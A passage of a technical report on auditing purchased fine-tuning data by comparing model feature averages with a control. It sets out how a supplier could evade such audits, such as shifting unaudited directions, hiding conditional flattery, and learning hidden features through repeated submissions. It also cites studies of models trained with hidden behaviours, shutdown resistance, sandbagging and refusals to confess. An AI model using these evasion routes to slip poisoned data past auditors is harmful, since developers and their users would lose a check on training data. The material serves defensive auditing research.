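Using several reference models can cover more possibilities, but averaging their results may hide a signal that appears in only one. Suppose a feature has a $z$ of 6 in one model and no real difference in four others. If the noise in the five models were independent, combining their $z$-values would give an expected value of only 2.7. The noise is probably correlated, because all five models process the same texts, and that would make the combined value even lower.

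It is better to test each model separately and investigate an alarm from any of them. With 65,536 latents per model, testing five models instead of one raises the Bonferroni threshold only from 4.95 to about 5.25. If unrelated models flag the same behaviour, the signal probably lies in properties of the text that many student models would learn. If only models closely related to the one that wrote the data flag it, the developer should be most cautious about training another model from that family.

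## Could someone who knows about the audit evade it?

Someone who knows about the audit could in principle evade it, because an audit measures only some of a dataset's averages, and a dataset can match the control on those and still change the model. But removing a signal from the averages usually removes part of its effect on training. Evasion is a concern only when someone tampers with the data deliberately, since an accidental tendency does not adapt to the audit. The auditing studies described so far looked for accidental tendencies or for traits planted by researchers who were not trying to defeat the audit.

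### Why hiding a signal should weaken it

If the log-linear view holds exactly, a supplier who changes the responses in a clean dataset but keeps their average $\psi$ the same does not change the trained model. If the auditor could measure the whole average, any dataset that passed would therefore be as harmless as the control.

Real audits measure only part of it. Let $v$ be the direction in which the model must move to show some behaviour, and suppose that every audited feature is a linear function of $\psi$. Let $c$ be the share of $v$'s length that lies within the audited directions. A dataset that matches the control on every audited feature can differ from it only in the remaining directions. For a shift of a given size, the largest possible effect on the behaviour is then

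$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

times what it would be without the audit. If $c$ is 0.9, 44% of the effect can survive, and if $c$ is 0.99, 14% can. An audit therefore has to cover a behaviour almost completely before evasion becomes expensive. General-purpose features don't come close. If $\psi$ has about 10,000 entries, as Syla and Li suggest, the 4,096 activations of one layer would capture about 41% of the squared length of an unrelated direction, and up to 77% of the effect could survive.

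A broader argument for averages does not depend on the log-linear view. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) compares gradient training with learning from statistical queries, in which the learner never sees an example and receives only approximate averages, over the data, of functions it chooses. The paper proves that if training batches are large relative to the precision of the gradients, gradient training can learn nothing that statistical queries could not. With small batches and precise gradients, it can in principle simulate any method that learns from individual examples.

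If the computer rounded gradients to the nearest 1/256, for instance, the proof that training can go beyond averages would apply to batches smaller than 32, and the proof that it cannot would apply only to batches well above 65,536. Developers often fine-tune with batch sizes in between, where neither proof applies. The first proof also uses networks designed for the purpose, so it does not show that ordinary language models learn in ways that averages miss.

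Even if training depends only on averages, it uses far more of them than an audit does. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) restates the result of Abbe and colleagues and gives the number of queries needed to imitate training as the number of updates times the number of parameters. For 1,000 updates of an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 8 trillion averages, compared with 65,536 in an audit of SAE latents. Many of the 8 trillion are surely redundant, but nobody has shown that 65,536 are enough.

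### Where an effect can survive

The most obvious gap is a feature that the audit does not measure. Suppose that $\psi$ has only two entries, each 0 or 1. The first records whether a response is warm in tone, which the auditor measures, and the second records some property of its phrasing, which the auditor does not. The averages are:

| | Warm tone (audited) | Phrasing (not audited) |
|---|---|---|
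| Control | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Candidate | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With 10,000 responses in each dataset, the expected $z$ for warmth is zero, and the dataset passes. A test of the phrasing would give a $z$ of about 14. Compared with training on the control, the first step of training on the candidate moves the model in the direction $(0, 0.10)$, so every answer with that phrasing becomes more likely, including answers to unrelated questions. If warmth and the phrasing usually occurred together, increasing the phrasing without changing warmth would be harder, and the audit would offer some protection even without measuring the phrasing.

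Errors in the log-linear approximation leave another gap, since the power law that Golowich and colleagues measured has no clear point beyond which further dimensions are negligible. Training can also change $\psi$ itself. Using gradients from the starting checkpoint avoids the approximation, but only for the first step. After the weights have moved by $\delta$, the average gradient is approximately

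$$\bar g(\theta+\delta)\approx\bar g(\theta)+\bar H\delta$$

where $\bar H$ is the average curvature, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Two datasets can have the same $\bar g$ and different $\bar H$, in which case the models trained on them begin to separate at the second step. An auditor could check for this by training briefly on both datasets and comparing the averages again, but this gives up much of the advantage of auditing before training.

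Dilution can also hide a shift, but it helps a supplier only if a shift too small for the audit to detect can still affect the model. In the mixtures that Hu and colleagues tested, the smallest shift the audit could detect was close to the smallest that affected the model. The gap could be much wider for an audit that measures less relevant features.

A behaviour that appears only in rare contexts can leave the overall average unchanged. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 prompts concern one topic. The candidate's responses to these score 0.99 standard deviations higher than the control's on a latent for flattery, and its other responses score 0.01 lower. The candidate and the control then have the same average over all responses. In the log-linear view, this is another case of an unmeasured feature. The vector $\psi(p,r)$ describes the prompt and the response together, so flattery on that topic can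 have its own direction, and the average along that direction does change. The latent doesn't detect this change because it measures flattery on any topic. The sycophancy that Madl's audits failed to identify was also conditional, since it appeared only when a user made a claim.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that deliberately poisoned data kept its effect through eleven data-level defences. Those defences removed or rewrote individual examples and did not compare a dataset's averages with a control's, so the result does not show whether such a comparison would have flagged the data.

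### Features the supplier does not know

A supplier can match the control only on features they know or can guess, so the auditor could keep the list of features secret or choose features at random after receiving the data. Some theory supports random features. In *Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures*, Chwialkowski, Ramdas and colleagues (2015) pick a random point and compute each dataset's average similarity to it, using a suitably smooth measure of similarity. If the two distributions differ at all, these averages differ with probability one.

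The guarantee sets no minimum size for the difference, and detecting a tiny one could take more data than the auditor has. For example, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically picks up only about 1/64 of a shift's length. Other random features lack even this guarantee. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2024) studies sines and cosines of random projections, a common shortcut for computing MMD. It proves that for any fixed number of these features, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions for which the test raises an alarm barely more often than it would if the distributions were identical, no matter how large the sample. To avoid this, the number of features has to grow with the amount of data, though it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

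Random features take little compute to calculate once the auditor has stored the activations, but they cannot restore information that the activations lack. If the reference model represents two kinds of text identically, any function of its activations will give the same result for both.

Secrecy also becomes less effective with each audit, because the supplier can learn something about the hidden features from every verdict. The audit's averages are what computer scientists call a linear sketch of the dataset, since they can be computed by multiplying a list of how often each possible example occurs by a matrix of features. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) shows that no fixed linear sketch gives reliable estimates of a vector's length against someone who can choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. The number of inputs that person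 needs is at most polynomial in the size of the sketch.

*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) determines that number almost exactly. With $k$ hidden measurements, about $k^2$ adaptively chosen inputs are enough to cause errors in nearly half the answers within some stretch of the interaction, even if the system answers only "long" or "short", has unlimited computing power and was designed with knowledge of the attack. Known defences, which limit what each answer reveals, stay accurate for roughly $k^2$ inputs, so no other fixed set of measurements can do much better.

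For 1,000 hidden features, $k^2$ is a million. A supplier who receives a few verdicts a year would learn little this way, but an automated service that accepts unlimited submissions would be far more exposed. The bound is only a rough guide for audits, because Cohen and Stemmer allow any vectors of real numbers as inputs, whereas a supplier has to submit plausible text. The bound also concerns errors in estimating a length, rather than harmful datasets that pass. It still supports limiting resubmissions, returning a verdict without detailed scores, and replacing the features from time to time.

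A supplier may not need any verdicts to evade the audit if the features are easy to guess, as they are when the auditor uses a well-known published autoencoder and a standard list of traits. Secrecy also has drawbacks. Honest suppliers cannot contest a false alarm without knowing what caused it, and outside researchers cannot check whether the audit works. One compromise is to publish the procedure and keep only the random choices secret.

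A search for an explanation, such as SALVE, is harder to prepare for than a fixed list, but it could still miss a change that no prompt describes well.

Adding reference models multiplies the computation and may provide less new information than expected. Different models share much of their linear structure, so a shift that is invisible in one may also be invisible in others. An unreleased starting checkpoint has an extra advantage as a reference model, because an outside supplier cannot use it to check in advance whether a dataset will pass.

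### Groups, variances and correlations

In the flattery example, the auditor can recover the signal by comparing averages within groups of similar prompts. For the 1,000 prompts on the affected topic, the expected $z$ is about 22, well above the Bonferroni threshold of about 6 for 512 groups and 65,536 latents. Choosing the groups is difficult, because a grouping that scatters these prompts among many others dilutes the signal again. If only 20 prompts concern the topic, the same shift has an expected $z$ of about 3, and the dataset passes.

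Testing variances does not require groups. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why a small set of examples cannot move an average far without increasing the variance. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples moves the average by $\delta$, those examples must lie about $\delta/\varepsilon$ from the rest, which adds at least about $\delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance along that direction. If 1% of the examples move an average by 0.1 standard deviations, they lie about 10 standard deviations from the rest and roughly double the variance.

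In high dimensions, such examples need not look unusual individually. An ordinary example's distance from the mean typically grows as the square root of the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions of unit variance it is about 64. An example that is 10 away in one particular direction is only about 1% further from the mean overall. The auditor can still detect a group of such examples by searching for the direction of greatest variance. Diakonikolas and Kane also prove a converse, that if no direction has unusually high variance, a small share of tampered examples cannot have moved the average very far. This guarantee applies only to the features that the auditor measures.

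A weak shift in every example leaves the variance unchanged, so the auditor must look for it in the average. The variance test also has difficulty with the flattery example, which raises the variance by only about 1%, giving an expected $z$ of 1.6 with 100,000 responses in each dataset. The test would work much better if the affected responses were extreme.

Correlations can reveal conditional behaviour that averages and variances miss. Suppose half the prompts contain a false claim and half the responses agree with the user. The correlation between these two features shows whether the responses agree with the true claims or the false ones, which their averages do not. The drawback is again the number of pairs to test.

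A more flexible test would not necessarily prevent evasion either. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2022) shows that tests designed to find any difference between two samples are vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, and proposes a more resistant version.

### What no test can detect

Every possible test of averages needs a minimum number of examples. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) considers how to test whether the vector of averages is zero or has a length of at least $\alpha$, when the data has $d$ independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Any test needs about $\sqrt d/\alpha^2$ examples, while estimating the vector to the same accuracy takes about $d/\alpha^2$. With 4,096 features and $\alpha=0.1$, this is roughly 6,400 examples to detect a shift and 410,000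 to estimate it, ignoring constant factors. Detecting that a dataset has shifted can therefore take far less data than finding the direction of the shift. Testing groups within the data separately takes more examples, because each group needs its own 6,400, or about 3.3 million in total for 512 groups.

The limits become stricter if the test has to ignore some share $\varepsilon$ of arbitrary examples. An auditor might want this because a few examples differ for harmless reasons, or because someone may have tampered with the control. Canonne and colleagues point out that a single corrupted example can fool the simplest test, even after the removal of obvious outliers. Against someone who has seen the rest of the data, a robust test needs about

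$$\max\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\alpha^2},\ \frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{\alpha^4}\right)$$

examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In the same example, tolerating 2% of arbitrary examples raises the requirement from about 6,400 to 16,000.

If the shift is smaller than the tolerated share, no amount of data is enough to detect it. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that when two distributions have averages that close, someone can add different corrupted examples to each so that the resulting mixtures are identical. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) states more generally that if a share $\varepsilon$ of the data may be corrupt, no method can reliably distinguish two distributions whose probabilities differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ for every event.

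This limit does not apply if the control is trustworthy and the auditor treats every difference as suspicious, because then more data always reveals smaller shifts. But such an audit would reject almost every dataset. If the auditor tolerates harmless differences, a supplier can use that tolerance to hide harmful ones, and collecting more examples does not prevent this.

Making the MMD test tolerate corrupted examples also makes it less sensitive. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) describes a robust version that raises the alarm threshold in proportion to the share of corrupted examples it tolerates. With a Gaussian kernel, tolerating 2% raises the threshold by 4% of the largest possible distance between two datasets. The test's robustness guarantee does not cover a mild change in every example, and harmless style differences between two suppliers often take that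 form, so the auditor still has to measure such differences on clean datasets.

Canonne and colleagues show that keeping the clean data secret reduces the number of examples a test needs, because a supplier who has not seen the data cannot tailor corrupted examples to it. In the example with a 2% tolerance, the number given by the formula falls from about 16,000 to about 8,000. However, the test that achieves this is too slow to run on large problems, and they give strong evidence that no efficient test has this advantage. All these results assume independent, normally distributed features, so for real activations they indicate how the difficulty grows but do not give reliable sample sizes.

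### Records of where the data came from

Records of a dataset's origin can help auditors catch evasion that statistics alone would miss. If a supplier declares which model, instructions and filters produced a dataset, the auditor can use them to generate a closely matched control. An undeclared system prompt would then be a difference between the two datasets, and the auditor could set a lower threshold, which leaves less room for evasion. The auditor needs access to the declared model and has to pay for generating the text, and the method works only for synthetic data. For text written by people, the auditor can still use the records to define groups to test, such as one for each contractor or website.

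Records also allow later investigation. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which looks for poisoning by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model, concludes that such an audit depends on keeping the base model and information about its origins. It warns that harmless changes from fine-tuning are hard to distinguish from poisoning.

A supplier can falsify records, or may not know how someone else produced the data. Regenerating a sample can expose a false declaration only if the regenerated data differs in the features that the auditor compares, so this check has the same blind spots as the rest of the audit. Signed logs from the company that runs the generating model would be harder to fake. They would show which instructions the model received, but not whether those instructions, or the model itself, would give the data an unwanted tendency.

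## How does it compare with reading the data or testing the trained model?

A developer who doubts the averages can read the data instead, or train a model on it and test the result. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how well readers predict the effects of training, and a benchmark from February 2026 measured how often testers find a hidden behaviour in a trained model. None of the three tested feature averages on the same task, so the comparison is indirect.

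### Readers with a list of eight behaviours

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read datasets of 150 prompts and responses and predict how training on each would change a model. The researchers chose from eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving or talking like someone from the nineteenth century. Four researchers failed an attention check in which the data openly displayed one of the behaviours. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. They saw ten examples by default, opened the rest in 35% of trials, and spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each trial.

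The figures given earlier, 63% for the researchers and 86% for the frontier model (GPT-5.6 Sol), depend on a scoring rule that Ye and colleagues changed after the study. Each dataset had one target behaviour, but when Ye and colleagues trained on the datasets again, they found that each dataset also induced at least one of the other seven behaviours. They therefore counted any behaviour that the dataset induced as correct, which raised the score for random guessing from 12.5% to 50%. If only the target counts, the researchers were right in 21% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 57%.

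Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain under the new rule comes from one answer, that the trained model resists shutdown. Training on 43 of the 64 datasets had this effect, so always giving that answer would have scored 67% without reading any data, more than the researchers scored. GPT-5.6 Sol gave it in 64 of the 82 trials where it missed the target, and was marked correct in 44 of them. Its 57% score on the target is better evidence that it learned something from the data.

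People and models also tended to miss the same side effects. Ye and colleagues chose datasets at four levels of difficulty, based on how many of three AI readers named the target. The researchers who read the datasets scored 24 points above chance on the easiest and 5 points above chance on the hardest, so adding a human reader to an AI reader may catch few extra problems.

The study doesn't measure false alarms, because every dataset had a side effect and participants couldn't answer "none". Real auditors also don't have a list of eight behaviours to choose from. When Claude Opus 4.8 read datasets from the full collection of 6,575 and proposed up to four side effects of its own for each, one of its proposals fully matched the target for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for another 37%. Ye and colleagues cite feature-based methods as candidates for this task, but they tested only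 people and language models.

### Forecasts that combine reading with base rates

Chen and colleagues asked forecasters to predict, yes or no, whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given failure more common. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). They measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. They tested forecasters on the five strongest models and nine datasets that they had held back.

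Frontier models asked directly had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. The best system scored 0.801. It uses one language model to sample 100 to 200 of a dataset's examples and write a short report, and another to rate how coherently the data pushes towards each failure. A logistic regression then combines four numbers: the rating for the failure in question, the highest rating for any failure, how often that failure increased in earlier experiments, and how often the model already shows it.

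Much of the system's success doesn't come from reading the data. It still scored 0.736 without the two ratings. How often each failure increased in earlier experiments was enough on its own to score 0.713, better than every frontier model asked directly, because some failures increase much more often than others. But that frequency can't help a developer choose between two datasets, since it is the same for both. When Chen and colleagues compared cases within a single failure mode, the system scored 0.70 without the ratings and 0.79 with them.

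Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset. A language model removed 244 that it judged to show one of the predicted failures. As a control, they deleted 244 at random. The table shows how much training raised the rate of misaligned multiple-choice answers, in percentage points, averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Model | All conversations | Forecast-based removal | Random removal |
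|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Forecast-based removal worked better than random removal on two models but worse on GPT-4.1. Random removal doubled the increase in Qwen3.5-4B, which suggests that some of these differences are chance variation between training runs. Filtering also showed no clear benefit in longer conversations with GPT-4.1. An AI judge rated these conversations for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, giving an average of 2.95 without filtering and 2.91 with it.

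UltraChat may contain little to remove. When Chen and colleagues made sycophantic business advice 10% of the data, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another. Some flaws remained hard to recognise. In a labelled mixture, a language model found only 2% of the sandbagging examples without the forecasts and 21% with them, perhaps because a single mediocre answer looks harmless.

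### Why the scores cannot be ranked

| Study | Data | Prediction | Known in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 150 examples, mostly built to look ordinary | Which behaviour a dataset induces | A list of eight behaviours | 57% for the model, 12.5% by chance |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 examples, many with a planted flaw | Whether a failure increases | The failure, with sample questions | AUROC of 0.801, 0.5 by chance |
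| Wang and colleagues | Filtered output of teachers with a hidden preference | How often a model names the target | The target | Right direction for three of four targets |
| Bhalla and colleagues | About 260,000 preference pairs | Changes in groups of latents | No particular behaviour | $R^2$ of 0.9 |

These results don't show which method is best. Ye and colleagues would probably have measured a lower accuracy with a list of 80 behaviours, and Chen and colleagues would probably have measured a higher AUROC with more blatantly harmful datasets. Chen and colleagues could not run the average-activation forecast on their proprietary models because it needs access to activations. The nearest substitute they report is the model's rate of misaligned answers before training, which scored 0.410 on its own. That rate doesn't depend on the dataset, so its score is not evidence against using averages.

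A few small experiments compare both approaches on the same data. Wang and colleagues searched their datasets for keywords and had GPT-4o judge the meaning of the text. Both methods forecast 0% for every target, while average activations correctly predicted the direction of three of the four changes. But filtering had already removed any hints of the targets, so the keyword search and GPT-4o were likely to fail. SALVE, which uses average log-probabilities, also beat a language model that read number sequences. For visible differences in tone or film genre, however, GPT-5 did about as well as latents or better. Averages therefore seem most useful when the text contains little that a reader would recognise.

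### What a clean result is worth

Testing a trained model measures its behaviour directly, but only on the prompts that the testers try. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool used a helper model to write many text openings for the tested model to continue, which raised this to 58.0%.

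Success depended heavily on the behaviour. In ordinary conversation, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. Success also depended on how the model was trained. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less on models trained on demonstrations, a common form of purchased data. Sheshadri and colleagues had also trained all the models not to confess. A model with an accidental side effect would not have had this training, so the side effect might be easier to find, though it might be harder to find if it is weaker than a planted behaviour.

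Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a dataset has taught a hidden behaviour, and that a test finds such behaviours 35.5% of the time without false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.10\times0.645}{0.10\times0.645+0.90}\approx 6.7\%$$

With a 58% success rate, it would fall to about 4.5%.

If a reader finds no problem in 300 randomly chosen examples, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the dataset's examples have one, provided the reader would recognise it. If a comparison of average features finds no difference, that result covers every example, but only for the features measured. With 50,000 examples in each dataset and 65,536 latents, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.037 standard deviations in any one latent.

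The approaches also differ in whether someone must name the behaviour first. Reading the data or examining latents can suggest behaviours that nobody suspected, while multiple-choice tests cover only behaviours chosen in advance. An open-ended investigator doesn't need a list of candidate behaviours, but it often fails to identify the behaviour.

The time and computation each method needs depend on the size of the data and the model. A person who spent a minute on each of 50,000 examples would need about 21 working weeks. A language model can read them all in much less time, and computing averages requires running each dataset through the reference model once. Testing requires training a model and then collecting many answers from it. The multiple-choice tests of Chen and colleagues take 64,000 answers per model to cover all 16 failures. If a problem is found only after the full model is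 trained, the training also has to be repeated.

### Checking 50,000 purchased examples

Developers often train models on data they did not write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists private datasets and text generated by other models among the model's training sources. Suppose a company buys 50,000 customer-service answers, averaging 500 tokens each, to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters. The supplier says 12 contractors produced them with help from a commercial language model.

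The company first has people read 300 random examples, before anyone sees a list of flagged features that might influence their judgement. The readers find nothing wrong. The company then runs the data through the checkpoint where training will start and compares it with two controls, which are that model's own answers to the same prompts and a dataset bought earlier that caused no trouble. A difference that appears against both controls is less likely to be ordinary customer-service style.

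Most of the flagged latents concern greetings and formatting. One, labelled "reassurance", is 0.06 standard deviations higher, which gives a $z$ of about 9. The company compares contractors and finds that nearly all of the difference comes from one who supplied 4,000 answers. In those answers, the shift is about 0.75 standard deviations.

The company now knows where to read, so someone reads 100 of the contractor's answers with the strongest activation, mixed with 100 from other contractors without being told which are which. A language model checks all 4,000. Many of the contractor's answers promise a refund or a delivery date that nothing in the conversation supports. Each promise could be true, since a real employee might have looked up the order, which is why the first readers saw no problem. Bhalla and colleagues' audit of Dolci also led from averages to examples. Goodfire reports that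 many of the pairs that weakened refusals used a fictional setting to justify an unsafe request.

A training trial can test whether the model will learn to make false promises and whether it will also become overconfident about medicine or software, neither of which can be established by reading the data. The company trains on three versions of the data: all 50,000 examples, the 46,000 from the other contractors, and a random 46,000. The random version shows whether any improvement comes from removing these particular answers or just from having less data.

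It trains each version twice with different random seeds, because side effects don't always recur. Ye and colleagues retrained on 540 datasets that had each induced a target behaviour, and only 66% induced it again by the same standard. Some of the original effects may have been due to chance, but one training run without side effects is still weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

Six runs of three passes each would take about 15 hours on one H100 and cost about $45 at the price assumed earlier, so the company could afford a trial for a dataset and model of this size whatever the averages showed. The averages are useful here mainly for choosing which examples to remove and which behaviour to test. With a model 50 times as large, the same six runs would cost over $2,000, and the company might run the trial on a smaller model instead.

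Some evidence suggests that a smaller model would be informative. Chen and colleagues gave three frontier forecasters the results of training weaker models on the same data, which raised their AUROC from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Results from a single weaker model provided most of the gain. In Ye and colleagues' collection, 82% of the datasets that affected a model with 1.7 billion parameters had the same effect on one with 14 billion. That supports acting on a bad result from a small model, but it doesn't show that a clean result is reliable.

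Suppose the models trained on all the data make unsupported claims in 8% of answers to unrelated questions, compared with 5% for those trained without the contractor's answers and 8% for those trained on the random selection. With 2,000 answers for each version, the three-point difference is nearly four standard errors. If it appears with both seeds, the company has good reason to reject the contractor's answers or have them rewritten. If the models trained without those answers had also reached 8%, the cause would probably be elsewhere in the data, and the company would have to look at the other flagged features.

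If the averages and the readers had both found nothing, the company should still run the trial and ask which model helped write the answers. If that model is from the same family as its own, using SALVE to search for a hidden preference would be worth the extra computation. Whatever the trial shows, the company should test the final model for unsupported promises, because it will also train that model on other data.
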